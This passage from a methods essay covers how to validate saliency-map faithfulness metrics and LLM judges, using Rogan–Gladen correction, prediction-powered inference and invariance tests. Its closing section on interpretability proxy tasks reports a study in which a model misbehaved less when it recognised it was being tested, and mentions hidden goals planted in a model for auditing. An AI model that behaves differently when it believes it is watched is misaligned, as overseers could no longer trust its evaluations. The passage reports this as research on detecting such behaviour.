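Other researchers take low agreement as a sign that a metric is faulty. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read scanned documents. Five of its faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in similar orders. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues call them unreliable. Both metrics also failed to separate the methods statistically, which is some further evidence that they are unreliable. But some of the disagreement could arise because infidelity tests whether the size of each saliency value predicts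 a change in output, while deletion uses only the order of the values. The same may be true of KL-Nec, which Jia and colleagues judged unreliable on similar grounds.

The correlation between two metrics doesn't show whether one of them is faulty or they test different claims. A better check is to keep the claim the same and vary something the metric isn't meant to measure, such as the random seed or the sample of pixels. If the ranking changes, the measurement is unreliable. Switching from the most relevant pixels to the least relevant changes the claim, so a different ranking doesn't necessarily mean the metric is faulty.

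The colour used to fill the gaps is harder to classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, input × gradient ranked first with the average fill, while SHAP ranked first with random colours. Few users of a saliency map would care which fill was used, which suggests a measurement problem, but Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices are part of the claim or part of the procedure.

Their view could let a researcher defend any odd result as the answer to a different question. They try to prevent this by asking evaluators to state and justify the claim they are testing. Their definition also requires an assessment to use the model's output for the original or an altered input, which rules out scores against a bounding box because they use neither. So when a box score and a deletion score disagree, a researcher can't defend the box score as another specification of faithfulness, and needs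 separate evidence that it tracks what the model relied on.

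## Checking cheap labels against a small trusted set

Researchers can check cheap labels by labeling a small random sample of explanations twice. The first label is the cheap one, such as whether a saliency map's peak falls inside a box. The second is a trusted label, which might come from altering the marked region and rerunning the classifier. Researchers who can't get trusted labels for 10,000 maps may be able to get them for 100. Comparing the two labels shows how often the cheap one is wrong and whether its errors could change which method ranks first.

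### When the cheap ranking is right

Suppose both labels are yes or no, and the trusted one is correct. A method's true rate θ is the share of its explanations that are faithful, and its observed rate p is the share that pass the cheap test. Sensitivity is the share of faithful explanations that pass, and specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that fail. Manufactured failures lower sensitivity, and hidden failures lower specificity.

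Every explanation that passes is either faithful or a hidden failure, so

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, rearrange this as a straight line:

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

If two methods, A and B, have the same sensitivity and specificity, the last term cancels when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

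p_A − p_B = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (θ_A − θ_B)

The cheap label therefore ranks the methods correctly whenever the factor sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, is positive. If J is zero, every method gets the same observed rate, and if it is negative, the ranking is reversed. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) relies on the same property, that scores keep their order when the noisy score is an increasing linear function of the clean one.

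Labels can contain many errors and still rank methods correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.7, so two methods with true rates of 0.60 and 0.50 have observed rates of 0.62 and 0.55. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so researchers need about twice as many explanations to detect it.

### Errors that depend on the method

The derivation fails if the label's error rates differ between methods. In this example, the label has the same sensitivity for both methods, but unfaithful explanations are labeled faithful much more often when they come from method B.

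| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Faithful explanations that pass | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Unfaithful explanations that pass | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Observed rate | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Method A is better than method B by 0.10 but appears worse by 0.12. J is positive for both methods (0.8 and 0.4), so a positive J does not guarantee the correct ranking. With the other numbers unchanged, method B appears better than method A whenever method B's false positive rate exceeds 0.26.

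The 100 bird photographs were an extreme case, because the method that always marks the bird had a false positive rate of 100%.

Coarse boxes could favour blurred maps in the same way. When a sharp map is wrong, its peak may be on an isolated speck outside the box, such as a bright leaf, and the map fails. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so isolated specks fade and the peak moves to where saliency is densest, often the middle of the bird. If the classifier relied on the beak, that peak is also wrong, but it is inside the box. Unfaithful blurred maps would then pass more often than unfaithful sharp ones, although a mask of the beak would catch both.

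*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* reports that smoothing the maps considerably improved some methods' localisation scores on mosaics, though the size of the improvement varied between networks. Part of that improvement may be genuine, because smoothing can remove real noise from a map. Researchers would need trusted labels for both the smoothed and the original maps to find out how much of it is genuine.

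*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of automatic judges reversing a ranking, though they judged language models' answers instead of explanations. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048, but two automatic judges rated it less accurate, by 0.127 and 0.115. The judges could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers.

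### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

If researchers know a label's error rates, they can solve the straight-line equation for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automatic judges. The estimate is (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.60 for method A and (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.50 for method B, which restores the correct order.

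It does so only because the formula uses separate error rates for each method. If a researcher used the average specificity, 0.70, for both, the estimates would be 0.47 for method A and 0.67 for method B, and the correction would widen the false lead from 0.12 to 0.20.

The error rates also have to be well measured. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, so the corrected estimate is 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

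With even fewer trusted labels, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses an automatic judge to check whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimates the judge's specificity from three labels, so the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one mistake by the judge changes it by 1/3. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

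A trusted set can also differ from the data it is meant to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 trusted pairs of review comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The trusted set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls it "plausible but untested" that the error rates carry over to such pairs. Applying a box's error rates on Grad-CAM maps to RISE maps would require a similar assumption, which the reversal example gives reason to doubt.

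### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = proxy mean on the large set + average of (trusted − proxy) on the trusted sample

Suppose 70% of a method's 10,000 maps pass the box test, so the proxy mean is 0.70. In a random sample of 100 maps with trusted labels, 71 pass the box test but 60 are faithful. The average gap is 0.60 − 0.71 = −0.11, so the estimated share of faithful maps is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59.

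The trusted sample alone already gives 0.60, so the benefit of the cheap labels is greater precision. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of the gap / n + variance of the proxy / N )

where n is the size of the trusted sample and N is the size of the large set. Suppose that 15 of the 100 maps pass only the box test and 4 are faithful but fail it. The gap then has a variance of about 0.18, and the interval is 0.59 ± 0.083. The trusted labels alone give 0.60 ± 0.096. Reaching the narrower interval without the box labels would take about 133 trusted labels instead of 100, a useful but modest saving.

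If the two labels had disagreed on 30 maps instead of 19, the interval would have been wider than the one from the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = trusted mean + λ × (proxy mean on the large set − proxy mean on the trusted sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and the example again gives 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.71) = 0.59. With λ = 0, the estimate does not use the cheap labels. The method sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so a poor proxy gets little weight.

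Prediction-powered inference works even when the label's errors differ between methods, but each method then needs its own trusted sample. Fiedler's biology comparison shows the effect of using one trusted sample for all the models. The numbers are estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen; the true lead was 0.048.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
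| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Sharing the error rates made the reversal worse, as in the example with the average specificity. Separate error rates gave intervals more than 0.9 wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead by a factor of about three.

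Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction between them, and distrusting the comparison if the values clearly differ. This check helps but can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead under both judges.

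### When the trusted label measures the wrong thing

Both corrections estimate what the score would have been if every explanation had a trusted label. They adjust for errors in the cheap label, but they can't help if the trusted label also measures something other than faithfulness.

Suppose an ornithologist outlines the birds in some of the 100 photographs, and a researcher uses these outlines to correct the score based on boxes. The method that always marks the bird passes both the box test and the outline test in every photograph, so the average gap between them is zero and the corrected score stays at 100 when it should be 80. More outlines would make the researcher more confident in the wrong score. Similarly, manual boxes can correct the pseudo-boxes used in weakly supervised localisation, but the corrected score still measures agreement with boxes.

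The trusted label therefore has to come from running the model. If altered images cause a consistent error in these labels, a correction based on them will carry the error over to the whole set.

### Changing what matters and what does not

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a test of automatic judges that goes beyond agreement with a fixed set of labels. They edit the text being judged and check whether the verdict changes. It should change if the edit affects what the judge is supposed to measure, and stay the same otherwise.

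The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "in all basins" makes the claim too broad, so the verdict should change. Reordering the clauses or changing the formatting should not affect the verdict. Three people independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences to establish which edits changed the claim, so the correct answers didn't depend on another language model.

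The test measures invariance (S), the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity to relevant change (R), the share of relevant edits after which it changes. Both are needed because a judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the relevant edits. The judges detected edits that made a claim broader more often than edits that made it more confident, and removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. Most of the seven were small, inexpensive models, so stronger judges might do better. Some judges may also have detected a change that was too small to alter their verdict.

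Chen and colleagues also found that human labels can be a weak standard. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Guessing would match 50%. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content of the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested only judges of text, but the idea could be extended to scores for explanations. These scores should depend on how well the explanation matches what the model relied on. A researcher could keep a map that marks a duck and retrain the classifier until it relies on the water instead. The map would no longer be faithful, so a valid score should fall. A deletion score could fall, but a box score would stay the same, giving it an R of zero for this change, because the map and the box are unchanged.

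For the other half of the test, the researcher could redraw the box around the duck's head. This doesn't change the classifier or the map, so a valid score should stay the same, but the box score may change.

A judge that reads only the written reasoning would also have an R of zero if the researcher kept the text the same and changed whether the hint had affected the answer.

Part of this idea appears earlier in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which tests whether explanation metrics stay stable under minor noise and react to serious disruption. To check the procedure, the paper uses one metric built not to react to disruption and another that returns random scores. As intended, the first failed the disruption test and the second failed the noise test.

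### The debate over proxy tasks

Interpretability researchers have a similar disagreement about how to measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

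The team's main argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's internal activity into simpler features. The team judged them by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how to interpret a lower error that was still above zero. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data. This was mostly false, and the team then gave the research lower priority.

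Some proxy tasks also have a known answer. In one that the team describes, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The hidden goal is more like a planted answer in synthetic data than a box drawn by an annotator, and finding it is good evidence that a method can reveal something about a model.

The usual reply is that a proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy if it does, but its post doesn't specify how often to check or what result should count as a divergence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical response,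 argues that attention to the metric crowds out attention to understanding. If so, researchers may have little reason to look for divergence.

The post's opening example supports both sides. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Work on a practical problem had exposed a broken measure, as the team hoped such work would. But the researchers had reason to be suspicious because the rate had unexpectedly dropped to zero, and they might not have noticed a proxy that drifted gradually.

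Repeated trusted samples would reveal some of this drift. If a box's false positive rate rose from 0.10 to 0.50, about 2 of 20 unfaithful maps would pass in an early sample and about 10 of 20 in a later one, which is hard to miss. Detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 reliably would take about 200 unfaithful maps in each sample. Researchers can collect such samples only for models they can run today, so a proxy for the behaviour of future models has to rest partly on an argument that those models will resemble current ones.
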